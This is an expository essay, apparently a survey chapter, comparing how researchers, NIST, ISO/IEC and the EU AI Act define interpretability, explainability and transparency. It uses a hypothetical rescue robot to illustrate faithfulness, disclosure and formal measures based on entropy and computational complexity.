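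*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. In regression, where the target is a number, Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best. In classification, where the target is a label such as "search", no method was consistently ahead. The study included no black boxes, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a transparent model, but it cites a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against such a trade-off.

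They did find that methods that search for the smallest possible model took significantly longer to train. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) likewise puts building small, sparse models for tables first among ten technical challenges for the field. For a robot with three readings, it is practical for the manufacturer to train both a readable model and a network on the same records and measure the difference.

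*A transparent last step.* Some designers keep the large network and make only its final calculation readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) do this in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*. Their model predicts with a weighted average of the labels in the training data:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

The weights add up to 1. If "search" counts as 1 and "skip" as 0, then for room 12 the robot might give Room C a weight of 0.6, another skipped room 0.3, and Room A, which the crew searched, 0.1. The prediction is 0.1, so the screen shows "skip". Miftachov and colleagues measure how easy such a list is to inspect by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of cases that share the weight. The perplexity is about 2.5 here, but it would be 500 if the weight were spread evenly over 500 rooms, and that list would be too long to read at a doorway.

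On 55 datasets, the model performed about as well as other pretrained networks for tables. The teammate can see that the robot did rely on Room C, but she can't see why the network placed room 12 near Room C, because that happens in the many layers before the average. Only the last line of the calculation meets the condition I ≃ L.

*Images and text.* Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. She claims only that designers can build "some forms of interpretability" into such models without losing accuracy, which is a weaker claim than the one about tables. She describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, and a network that shows which typical image it matched is somewhere in between. A photograph's features are pixels, and a reader would learn nothing from a short rule about pixel 4,012, so an image model has to compute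 meaningful features first. The self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola kept nearly all its accuracy on handwritten digits, but it still used a neural network to find the pen strokes.

For text, the evidence is more indirect. Miftachov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Han and colleagues, who reconstructed language models' predictions with high accuracy by treating them as weighted averages over the examples in the prompt. They point out that nobody designed this structure into the models. The reconstruction is also an outside tool, so it doesn't make the language model transparent in Rosenfeld and Richardson's sense. Neither case shows that a person can follow a whole image or text model without the model losing accuracy.

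### Transparency as disclosure

Rosenfeld and Richardson are wrong that transparent interpretations provide "full information about the agent's intention", at least for an agent that moves around. A person can use the three-question tree to tell which rooms the robot will skip, but not where it is, which floor it will check next or whether it is stuck behind a door.

*A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021) summarises how the philosophers Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi define transparency. They define it as the possibility of accessing information, intentions or behaviour that somebody has deliberately revealed, which users can then draw on in their own decisions. By this standard, a manufacturer that publishes every weight of its network has been transparent about the network,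 even if no reader can use the file. Locking a decision tree with only three questions in a sealed unit would not be transparent, however simple the tree is.

Rudin's term "black box" covers both of these robots, because she applies it to functions that are too complicated for anyone to understand and to functions that are trade secrets. The company behind the sealed tree can solve the problem by publishing it, but publishing the network would do little. Disclosing even a simple fact can matter a great deal. For example, COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If told, they could correct for it without understanding anything else about the system.

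Verhagen and colleagues also describe Joel Walmsley's division of transparency into two kinds. *Functional transparency* concerns how the system works, either in general or in one decision, which correspond to global and local interpretations. *Outward transparency* concerns the system's relation to developers and users, including the reasons for its design and its known limits. The rescue crew needs both. A readable tree shows that the robot skips unstable rooms, but only the manufacturer can tell the crew that this rule came from records of rooms nobody had entered.

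### The situation-awareness-based model

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed what an agent should disclose to the person supervising it. They started from situation awareness, a term from the study of pilots and other operators. The engineer Mica Endsley defines it as perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The *situation-awareness-based agent transparency model* applies these steps to the agent itself, so that the operator can perceive, comprehend and predict what it does.

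| Level | What the operator should know | On the handheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing and trying to do | "Outside room 12. Checking second floor. Battery 40 percent." |
| 2 | Why it is doing it | "Skipping room 12: collapse risk is 70 percent, limit is 60." |
| 3 | What it expects next, and how sure it is | "Room 13 in one minute. Dust on sensor: risk may be 15 points off." |

Each level builds on the one before it, so a designer normally shows level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three. Only level 2 resembles the interpretations that Rosenfeld and Richardson discuss. A completely readable model can still provide no information for levels 1 and 3, because the battery and the route are not part of the function that returns "search" or "skip".

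Chen and colleagues consider an agent transparent if it enables the operator to understand its intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. This requires more than disclosure in Turilli and Floridi's sense. A screen that displays 200 sensor values discloses a lot, but it doesn't meet Chen's definition if the operator can't tell from them what the robot is about to do.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee for the US military, combines this definition with an older one, "the understandability and predictability of the system". It then divides transparency into *display transparency*, which gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, and *explainability*, which provides the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation after the fact. The committee thinks that people under time pressure will rely mainly on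 the display, and that explanations will mostly help them build a better mental picture of the system for next time.

This division of labour makes sense for the teammate at the doorway. The handheld can show the collapse reading and the next room while she works, and she can study the whole tree at the debriefing. But she needs some information about the robot's past decisions immediately. If she wants to overrule "skip" for room 12, she has to know within seconds whether the robot took heat into account.

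The National Academies also want the display to convey uncertainty, and distinguish several sources of it. The data may be unreliable (dust on the sensor), the system may have misclassified the situation (a curtain taken for a leaning wall), its forecast may be wrong, or the recommended action may not bring the desired result. A single confidence figure, such as 80 percent, would not show the crew which of these to worry about. The committee reports that results generally improve as displays add levels, though some studies found that too much information did harm, and that researchers don't yet know which items are most worth showing.

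Disclosure is more urgent when a system learns. An operator can memorise how a fixed machine behaves, but if the system keeps changing, the committee expects her mental picture of it to go out of date, as it would each time the rescue robot was retrained.

### Two robots, each half transparent

Suppose one crew has the decision-tree robot with a very plain handheld. The robot runs exactly the three questions printed on the back of the device, and everyone on the crew knows them by heart. The screen shows only "search" or "skip". Rosenfeld and Richardson would call this robot transparent. But when it stops in a corridor, nobody knows whether it is taking a reading, waiting for orders or stuck. The teammate also can't apply the three questions to the room ahead, because the screen doesn't show her the readings.

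Another crew has a robot run by a network, and its screen covers all three levels by showing the robot's position and task, a reason for each decision, and the route ahead. The crew can plan around the robot and is rarely surprised by it. But nobody can follow how the network decides, and the reasons on the screen come from a surrogate. If this is the network that decides by heat while its surrogate decides by sound, the screen may read "Searching room 9: tapping heard" when the tapping made no difference. Level 2 would then look complete even though the reason shown was false.

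Chen's definition arguably rules this out, because someone who believes a false reason has not comprehended the agent's reasoning. But a designer who treats the levels as a list of items to display would miss the problem, since the list doesn't include a test of whether the stated reason is the real one. The National Academies require accuracy for explainability, but not for display transparency. A supplier could therefore fill an order for "a transparent rescue robot" with either machine. The fire service would do better to order a live display of position, readings and plans, and to ask separately for evidence that the displayed reasons match the model.

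## Why do other authors give interpretability and explainability different meanings?

The engineer who calls the rescue robot's network interpretable is right by Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition, and the engineer who disagrees is right by Rudin's. A third engineer could call the robot "comprehensible", a term for systems that supply words or pictures with their decisions.

Usage differs partly because these words developed in research communities with different interests. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 for words such as "explain" and "explanation", and noted which words appeared unusually often within 20 words of them. In language processing, the nearby words included "features" and "examples", which suggests that researchers explained decisions by pointing to parts of the data. At NIPS, a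 neural networks conference, they included "methods" and "algorithms", which suggests more interest in how a system turns inputs into outputs. Cognitive scientists wrote about participants and tasks because they were trying to explain the mind.

The definitions divide in much the same way as the word counts, though word counts are weak evidence of what authors meant. Some definitions concern whether a person can follow the model itself, while others concern what someone tells that person about it or what the person understands afterwards.

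### Opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems

Doran and colleagues call a system *opaque* if the user can't see how it turns inputs into outputs, either because the owner keeps the program secret or because reading it gives no insight. They call a system *interpretable* if the user can see, study and understand the mathematics that maps inputs to outputs. Their examples include decision trees and regression models, and they doubt that most users could interpret a deep neural network. A *comprehensible* system supplies symbols along with its output, usually words or pictures, and the user works out how the symbols relate to the output.

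Suppose the rescue robot's screen shows "skip" with the labels "leaning wall", "warm spot" and "tapping". One teammate concludes that the danger from the wall outweighed the signs of life, and another that the robot attributed the warmth to a boiler and the tapping to a loose pipe. The screen doesn't show which of them is right. A system is more comprehensible the more easily people can put its symbols together, but its inner workings can remain completely opaque. *The What, the Why, and the How* calls a comprehensible but opaque system a "communicating black box".

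That paper, *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), adds the condition that the symbols must give the user a suitable basis for further reasoning and action.

Doran and colleagues compare the two kinds of system to two ways a doctor might explain a diagnosis. She tells a patient the main findings and the diagnosis, but with other doctors she can trace the technical steps that led from the test results to the diagnosis. Which is better depends on the listener, so Doran and colleagues want research on both kinds of system to continue.

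In their view, though, neither kind of system produces an explanation, because users still have to supply the reasoning, and users with different background knowledge will reason differently. They call a system "truly explainable" only if it builds the line of reasoning itself, with an automated reasoner that combines the symbols with stored knowledge. If the robot had stored the fact that leaning walls can fall on a crew, it could print, "Skip, because the wall is leaning and could fall on you," which would settle the teammates' disagreement. But a reasoner that works only from the labels could also print a sensible argument that played no part in the network's decision, which Rosenfeld and Richardson would call a justification.

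Rosenfeld and Richardson cite Doran and colleagues' paper as consistent with their own definition of explainability, but it fits poorly. Under Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition, the user creates the explanation from an interpretation, and Doran and colleagues want to spare the user that work.

The 2020 survey *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* rejects the distinction between interpretable and comprehensible systems as unnecessary in practice. It argues that hidden workings limit how accurately an explanation can describe a model, so fidelity already covers the difference. That is reasonable for a tester who can open the model, but a fire crew with a sealed robot could receive a perfectly faithful explanation and have no way to confirm it by looking inside.

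### Rudin's objection to the word "explanation"

Rudin uses "interpretable" for models that provide their own explanations. She writes that designers have usually constrained such a model's form so that it is useful to someone or obeys known facts about the domain. For example, they might limit the robot to three questions, or require its estimate of danger to rise as a wall leans further. She thinks interpretability can't have an all-purpose definition, because a constraint that helps in one domain may not help in another.

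She says that in current usage, an explanation is a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box completely, it would be the same model and nobody would need the black box. This is a good argument about explanations that cover every decision, but it is less convincing for local ones. For example, "Collapse risk is above 60 percent; heat and sound made no difference" is entirely true of room 12, but nobody could replace the network with it.

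Rudin's best example concerns the COMPAS risk scores. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that that model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that includes race can imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS does not use race. She claims only that this is possible, because COMPAS is a trade secret. She suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

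Her wording would have helped the crew whose robot decided by heat while its surrogate decided by sound. "This robot has searched the rooms with tapping" is a true summary of the earlier rooms, but it is false as an explanation of how the robot decides, because the robot was responding to heat.

Rosenfeld and Richardson also distinguish a readable model from a readable imitation, but they call the readable model transparent and count both as sources of interpretability. Rudin's "interpretable" is therefore close to their "transparent".

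### Passive and active properties

Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treat interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as an active one. Interpretability is how much sense a model makes to a human observer, so the three-question tree is interpretable even when the robot is switched off. Explainability covers any action or procedure a model uses to clarify its internal functions, such as displaying a reason for each decision.

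Barredo Arrieta and colleagues don't keep to their distinction between passive interpretability and active explainability. A few lines later, they define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or provide its meaning, in terms a person can understand. As Verhagen and colleagues point out, that sounds like an activity. Calling explainability active is also a problem, because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues link it to post-hoc methods, which the model doesn't carry out itself. For example, an engineer fits a surrogate tree without changing the network.

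Their final definition adds an audience, for whom an explainable system "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". Clarity depends on who reads the details, so this supposedly active property depends partly on the reader. They also associate explainability with an interface that is both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. Rosenfeld and Richardson call these two qualities "faithful" and "explicit", and call the combination "transparent".

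### Disclosing and clarifying

Verhagen and colleagues are mainly interested in agents that explain their actions in terms of their goals and beliefs. They collected definitions of transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability, and found that at least one definition of each term was how understandable a system is to people. Their framework distinguishes what the agent does from what the person knows, and disclosing a fact from clarifying it.

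| | Disclosing | Clarifying |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Transparency | Explainability |
| What the person can know as a result | Interpretability | Understandability |

*Transparency* means disclosing relevant facts about the system, including its goals, beliefs, decisions and intended users. In Walmsley's terms, these facts may be functional or outward. *Explainability* means clarifying those facts by explaining what caused them and how they relate to one another. Verhagen and colleagues describe both as active and objective, because neither activity depends on the user's state of mind.

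*Interpretability* is the extent to which users can draw their own meaning from what the agent has disclosed. *Understandability* is the extent to which they know the clarified facts and how those facts depend on each other. Both are passive, and both are subjective because they vary with the user's background knowledge. The contrast between objective and subjective draws partly on a formal framework by Ciatto and colleagues.

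In one of their examples, an agent helping a rescuer after an earthquake discloses its goal of saving all children first. The rescuer might infer that the area contains many children and few adults. If the agent adds that it puts children first because they are the most vulnerable, she doesn't have to guess the reason. In another example, a robot decides to search a kitchen. If it discloses nothing, it is an *incomprehensible* system. Once it announces the decision, it is *interpretable*, and its teammate may suppose that it has detected something urgent. When it adds that its sensors show two trapped people, it becomes *understandable*.

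Verhagen and colleagues connect these stages to what the teammate can do:

- If she knows the decision, she can overrule it and choose the basement instead (controllability), or accept it and order the robot to go in first (directability).
- If she also knows the reason, she can dispute it (contestability), trace the decision to its cause (traceability), predict later decisions (predictability), and check whether the reasoning makes sense (verifiability).

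Interpretability and understandability are hard to keep separate. Some authors distinguish them by mental effort. In their account, interpreting means inferring the connections, while understanding means knowing them because the agent has clarified them. But a teammate who correctly infers why a robot chose the kitchen may know as much as one who read the reason on a screen.

The framework also has no separate term for faithfulness. Explainability requires information about causes, so a false reason arguably doesn't qualify. But verifiability requires only that the facts and their relations "make sense and sound valid". The statement about two trapped people would sound valid even if the robot actually enters any room with an open door.

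### Facts or labels?

Verhagen and colleagues object that what Rosenfeld and Richardson call "explainability" is understandability, because it refers to the user's ability to understand. They also argue that what Rosenfeld and Richardson call "interpretability" is explainability, because it means providing a representation of the algorithm's logic.

We can better see whether this disagreement is about facts if we first describe a case without the disputed words and then add each side's labels.

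| What happens | Rosenfeld and Richardson | Verhagen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The robot announces that it will search the kitchen | No term | Transparency |
| It shows how it reached the decision | Interpretability | Explainability |
| The teammate grasps how it reached the decision | Explainability | Understandability |
| The stated reason is the real one | Faithfulness | No separate term |

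Both sides could agree on everything in the left-hand column. The objection is mostly about labels, and "really" here means little more than "in our vocabulary". Verhagen and colleagues' explainability corresponds roughly to I in the restated formula, the step that produces a representation, and their understandability corresponds roughly to Eᵤ, what the user takes from that representation.

Other authors use the words in a way that is closer to everyday English. A teacher can explain something well to a pupil who doesn't understand it, so it is odd to define explainability as the pupil's ability to understand.

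The translation isn't exact, though. A printout of every weight in the network counts as an interpretation in Rosenfeld and Richardson's table, since it represents the model's logic. It clarifies nothing, so Verhagen and colleagues would have to call it transparency, not explainability. The terms missing from the table matter more, because changing the labels would not supply them. A fire service that ordered a robot using Verhagen and colleagues' definitions could receive one that announces its goals and gives plausible reasons, with no test of whether those reasons are true. An order based on Rosenfeld and Richardson's terms would include that test, but might not require the robot to report where it is going next.

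Verhagen and colleagues do make factual claims. For example, they claim that clarifying gives people more knowledge of a system than disclosing alone. Researchers can test this claim, but Rosenfeld and Richardson do not deny it.

### Official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has changed its definitions. NIST (2021), a draft on the risks of AI, treated all three words as descriptions of how people perceive a system. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, defines them differently.

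| Word | 2021 draft | Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Whether the output is enough to evaluate compliance | How far information about the system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it |
| Explainability | Whether people can easily understand the model's operations | A representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation |
| Interpretability | Whether people can use the output to make a meaningful decision | The meaning of the output in the context of the system's purpose |

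In 2021, NIST's definition of "explainability" was close to Rosenfeld and Richardson's because it depended on the user's understanding. By 2023, NIST used the word to mean a representation, which Rosenfeld and Richardson call "interpretability".

In the framework, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how", and interpretability "why". Verhagen and colleagues also use transparency for "what" questions, but they use explainability for both "how" and "why". Those two questions are often hard to separate. For room 12, "collapse risk was above the limit of 60 percent" answers both. NIST's definition of interpretability also covers whether the teammate knows that "skip" means "do not enter" and not "empty", which most of the other definitions miss.

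NIST describes its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* as a living document and has scheduled a formal review by 2028 at the latest. As of July 2026, version 1.0 was still the published version, and NIST had announced that a revision was in progress. A contract that cites the framework's definitions should therefore cite the version too.

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the first edition of TS 6254, a voluntary technical specification titled *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It classes both post-hoc interpretation and inherently interpretable components, which Rudin treats as rivals, as approaches towards explainability. It sets out objectives for ten groups, including users, developers, auditors and the people affected by a system's decisions. It also lists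 the audience's expertise among the properties of an explanation need.

The European Union's AI Act uses "transparency" broadly. In its introductory recitals, the word covers traceability and explainability, as well as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and telling deployers what the system can and can't do. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act entered into force in 2024, but companies do not have to comply with Article 13 yet. Zhong (2026) notes in *GFGE* that the Act's requirements depend on the context and don't call for the same kind of explanation for every output.

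### Usage in 2025 and 2026

None of these definitions has become standard. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists from companies and universities between December 2023 and September 2024 for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. Ten tied interpretability to a model's internals, such as how its weights change during training. Ten said that explainability concerns a model's outputs and decisions, regardless of its internal workings. These uses are closer to the definitions of Rudin and Doran than to those of Rosenfeld and Richardson.

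However, seven of the 15 interviewees considered the two words interchangeable, so at least two must have tied interpretability to internals and still accepted either word. The people from industry used simpler and more consistent terms than the researchers. With only 15 interviews, all about language processing, the counts can't show how common each usage is elsewhere, but they do show that specialists in a single field disagree.

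Zhong finds three positions in the literature. Some authors treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability, so that a model with transparent workings can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that explainable models are always interpretable, but that some interpretable models don't yield valid explanations. A third group uses the words interchangeably. Zhong chose the literature for a narrative review and says it can't show how common each position is. Zhong instead defines interpretability as how far an observer can derive understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account of it.

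Two recent papers appear to contradict each other. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that, in general, no model is explainable without being interpretable. Raj (2025) argues in the short paper *Clarifying Model Transparency* that a model can easily be explainable without being interpretable.

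For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability means connecting that structure to scientific knowledge. The decision tree with its feature names removed is interpretable in this sense because anyone can follow "x₁ ≥ 5". It becomes explainable when somebody recognises x₁ as heat and connects the 5 degrees to the warmth of a human body. They must find some structure to interpret before they can make that connection.

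Raj uses "interpretable" for a model that people can understand as a whole, and "explainable" for one whose individual decisions they can account for. In one of Raj's examples, a heat map shows which pixels led a network to recognise a handwritten 7, but the network as a whole remains obscure. Gambhir and colleagues could accept all of this, because they count probing a model's responses as partial interpretation. But they disagree with Raj about how much a person must understand before the word "interpretable" applies.

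### One message under eight schemes

The rescue robot displays, "I will search the kitchen because my sensors show two people." Suppose a neural network makes the decision and the teammate understands the sentence, but nobody has yet checked whether the stated reason is the real one.

The sharpest conflict is between NIST and Verhagen and colleagues. Both count the announcement as transparency, but Verhagen and colleagues count the reason as explainability, while under NIST's framework it mainly serves interpretability because it answers "why". If the fire service asks for "an explainable robot", two suppliers could each follow a published definition and deliver different displays.

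| Scheme | How it classifies the message | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Richardson | A local interpretation if it represents the model's logic; otherwise a justification | Whether it is faithful |
| Doran and colleagues | Symbols from a comprehensible system; part of a truly explainable one if an automated reasoner built the argument | Whether the system is opaque inside |
| Rudin | An explanation of a black box, which does not make the model interpretable | Whether it describes the calculation or only a trend in the predictions |
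| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Explainability, because the system gives a reason that is clear to this audience | Whether the model makes sense without the message |
| Verhagen and colleagues | Transparency in the announcement, explainability in the reason, understandability in what the teammate then knows | Whether the reason is the real one |
| NIST, version 1.0 | Transparency in the announcement, mainly interpretability in the reason | How the network turns sensor readings into a decision |
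| ISO/IEC, TS 6254 | A textual form of explanation | Which technical approach produced it |
| EU AI Act | Information that helps a deployer interpret the output, which is one part of transparency | What the robot's limits are |

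## Can interpretability be defined mathematically?

Rosenfeld and Richardson define explainability by what a user can understand, and most other definitions also depend on "understandable" or a word close to it. Nobody can calculate with that word, and the restated formula only moves the problem into the uptake function Uᵤ. A mathematical definition has to replace "understandable", and researchers have tried using a score in an observer's mind, a reduction in uncertainty, the time a computer needs to answer questions about a model, and a set of changes that must not change the model's output.

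### A score for each observer

In *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues define how interpretable an object X is to an agent A, which can be a person or a program. They write this as I_A(X), a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when A needs less effort to give X a meaning. Their example is the road sign, which uses symbols so that drivers can understand it quickly. They don't require measuring the number, since nobody can look inside A's mind. They use it only to rank objects, so I_A(X) > I_A(Y) means that A finds X more interpretable than Y.

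Explaining is then the activity of producing a more interpretable object from a less interpretable one:

E(X) = X′, with I_A(X′) > I_A(X)

The letters have nearly changed places since Rosenfeld and Richardson, because here E produces the new object and I_A belongs to the observer.

The inequality alone allows too much, because a drawing of a cat is more interpretable than a list of network weights. Ciatto and colleagues therefore add two conditions for cases where one model M′ explains another model M on a set of inputs Z:

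- M′ is *δ-admissible* if Δf(M(Z), M′(Z)) < δ, where Δf measures how differently the two models perform on Z.
- M′ is *ε-clear* for A if I_A(R′) − I_A(R) > ε, where R is a representation of M and R′ is a representation of M′.

If Z is a single room, the explanation is local. If Z contains every possible input, it is global.

For the rescue robot, M is the network, R is its list of weights, M′ is the surrogate tree and R′ is the three lines on the screen. If Δf is the share of rooms where the two models disagree, it equals 0.04, so the surrogate is admissible for a δ of 0.05. It is also clear to almost anybody, because it only has to be more interpretable than a list of weights. Ciatto and colleagues recognise that their condition can be read more or less strictly. On a strict reading, every representation of M′ must be more interpretable than the best representation of M. On a loose reading,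 some representation of M′ only has to be more interpretable than some representation of M, so the version of the tree in milliradians might pass even for a teammate who can't use it.

The distinction between a model and its representation is useful. When an engineer rewrites a surrogate model in percentages, she changes its representation, R′, but not the model itself, M′, so its admissibility stays the same. Rosenfeld and Richardson do not use separate symbols for the model and its representation.

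If only the order of the scores matters, though, rescaling them without changing that order should not change the verdict, but it can. Suppose the weights score 0.1 for the teammate, the three lines score 0.5, and ε is 0.3. The difference is 0.4, so the surrogate is clear. Squaring both scores keeps their order but gives 0.01 and 0.25, and with a difference of 0.24 the surrogate is no longer clear. Ciatto and colleagues' condition for a transparent model, I_A(R) > 1 − δ, has the same problem because it depends on the size of a score that they call unmeasurable.

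Ciatto and colleagues prove no theorems. They assume that each observer can rank any two objects by interpretability, which is doubtful unless a task is specified. In the apartment experiments, the ranking of the displays depended on whether people had to predict the model's answers or notice a bad one.

Clarity roughly captures explicitness. Admissibility captures faithfulness only with respect to outputs. For example, the surrogate uses sound while the network uses heat, but Δf is 0 on all the earlier rooms, so the surrogate is admissible there for any δ above 0.

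Ciatto and colleagues sketch a protocol instead of a measurement. The explainer offers a new representation or a simpler model, the recipient gives feedback, and they repeat this until the recipient understands or the explainer has no more detail to offer.

### A fall in uncertainty

Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, replace the hidden score with something an experimenter could estimate. They define the interpretability of an object Y, given an observation X, as how far X "reduces A's uncertainty about, or improves A's predictions of, Y". They give no formula. Information theory has a standard measure of uncertainty, entropy, which allows a restatement of the part about uncertainty. The formula is an addition to their definition:

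fall in uncertainty = H(before) − H(after), where H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The p's are the probabilities that the observer gives to the possible outcomes.

Suppose the robot is in a corridor and will enter either room 13 or room 14. The teammate has no idea which, so she gives each a probability of 0.5, and her uncertainty is 1 bit. Then the screen shows "Next: room 13". She mostly trusts the message, so she changes the probabilities to 0.9 for room 13 and 0.1 for room 14. Her uncertainty is now 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits, so the message has reduced it by 0.53 bits.

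Now suppose the screen is showing an old plan and the robot turns into room 14. The teammate's probabilities moved in exactly the same way, so the fall is still 0.53 bits, but her prediction has become much worse. One way to score a prediction is by surprise, −log₂ p, where p is the probability she gave to the room that the robot actually enters:

| Robot enters | Her uncertainty, before and after | Her surprise without the message | Her surprise with the message |
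|---|---|---|---|
| Room 13 | 1 bit, then 0.47 | 1 bit | 0.15 bits |
| Room 14 | 1 bit, then 0.47 | 1 bit | 3.32 bits |

The teammate's uncertainty depends only on what she believes, but the quality of her predictions also depends on what the robot does. The two measures agree on average if her confidence in the displayed plan matches how often the robot follows it. For example, if she is 90% confident and the robot follows the plan nine times in ten, her average surprise after seeing the message is 0.47 bits, the same as her uncertainty.

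A message can also increase a teammate's uncertainty while making her predictions better. Suppose that, out of habit, she is 90 percent sure the robot will enter room 13, although it is equally likely to enter either room. The screen shows "Next room undecided", and she changes her estimate to 50/50. Her uncertainty, measured as entropy, rises by 0.53 bits, but her average surprise falls from 1.74 bits to 1. A designer who used entropy alone would penalize this message even though it is accurate.

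Because Woodgate and colleagues join the two parts of their definition with "or", a misleading message can count as interpretable. They address this elsewhere by defining a useful explanation as one that is interpretable and contains truthful information. A tester can measure usefulness by checking whether people draw better inferences with the explanation than without it. They recognize that the problem is practical, noting that agents with conflicting goals may encourage one another to misread their plans.

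A true message can still be unfaithful, because it may describe the kitchen correctly without giving the robot's reason for entering it. To test faithfulness, the tester has to define Y as how the robot decides and check the message against Y.

The definition doesn't quite capture explicitness either. If everyone on a crew has memorized the decision tree, reading it again doesn't reduce their uncertainty, however easy it is to read. The result would be different if X included everything they had read before, so anyone who reports a number of bits should also state what the observer knew at the start.

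Like Ciatto and colleagues, Woodgate and colleagues offer a definition but no theorem. The entropy version assumes that people hold probabilities a tester can elicit. It also omits Woodgate and colleagues' concern that people sometimes need to understand an agent to keep their autonomy, whether or not that understanding helps them predict anything.

### The time needed to answer a question

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares classes of models by how much work a computer must do to answer questions about their decisions, so its measure of interpretability doesn't depend on an observer. To simplify the mathematics, the paper considers only models with two-valued features and two possible outputs.

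In this form, the rescue robot has the features "warm", "loud" and "unstable". All three are true of room 12, and the decision-tree robot skips it. Barceló and colleagues study four queries:

| Query | Question | Answer for the decision-tree robot |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | How few features must change to reverse the decision? | One, "unstable" |
| Minimum sufficient reason | What is the smallest set of features that settles the decision, whatever the others are? | "Unstable" |
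| Check sufficient reason | Does a given set of features settle the decision? | "Warm and loud" does not |
| Count completions | If only some features are known, how many of the possible inputs get "search"? | Two of the four kinds of warm room |

With three features, a computer can try all eight combinations. Each extra feature doubles the number. At a billion combinations a second, 50 features would take 13 days and 60 would take more than 36 years, so with many features the computation is practical only if the type of model allows a shortcut.

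The comparison covers three classes of models. Free binary decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, and they include ordinary decision trees. Perceptrons add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, as the one-neuron network does. Multilayer perceptrons are neural networks with layers of these units.

| Query | Trees and diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
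|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A method runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a method that fast for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and they expect #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, to be at least as hard as those.

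Barceló and colleagues call one class of models *strictly more c-interpretable* than another for a given query if the query belongs to a strictly easier complexity class for the first than for the second. Trees are strictly more c-interpretable than multilayer networks on every query in the table, and perceptrons are strictly more c-interpretable than multilayer networks on every query except counting. Neither trees nor perceptrons are more c-interpretable overall, because finding the shortest reason is easier for perceptrons and counting is easier for trees.

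The methods behind the table help explain this. To count the "search" inputs of a tree, a computer works upwards from the leaves and combines the counts at each question. To find the shortest reason for a perceptron's decision, it ranks the features by how strongly they favour that decision and keeps the strongest. A tree has no such ranking, and although the answers on the path to a leaf always determine the decision, a shorter set may also be enough. Finding the shortest set is hard even for a plain tree.

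Barceló and colleagues also prove that, for the minimum change query, networks with 3t + 3 layers are strictly more c-interpretable than networks with 9t + 27 layers, where t is any positive whole number and the weights have a limited number of digits. When t = 1, this compares 6 layers with 36. The proof doesn't show a difference between 6 layers and 10, and it relies on an unproven assumption about a hierarchy of complexity classes. The results in the table rely on better-known assumptions, such as P ≠ NP.

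These results are theorems, and neither of the previous two proposals has any. But they concern the worst case in a whole class, so they can't rank two particular robots. The tree with 4,096 leaves belongs to the favoured class. The one-neuron network is a perceptron, which Barceló and colleagues define as a multilayer perceptron with no hidden layers, so it belongs to both the easy class and the hard one.

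They assume nothing about people and say so. They present their work as a study of whether a formal notion matches common beliefs about a subjective one, and don't claim theirs is the definitive notion of interpretability. They acknowledge that the results depend on which queries one picks.

Their measure captures neither explicitness nor faithfulness. It measures how much computation is needed to answer a query correctly, and any correct answer is true of the model's outputs by definition, so faithfulness never varies. A computer might quickly find a shortest reason that contains 40 features, which would not help a person at a doorway. The counting query also treats all combinations of features as equally likely, although in a real building warm rooms may be loud more often than cold ones.

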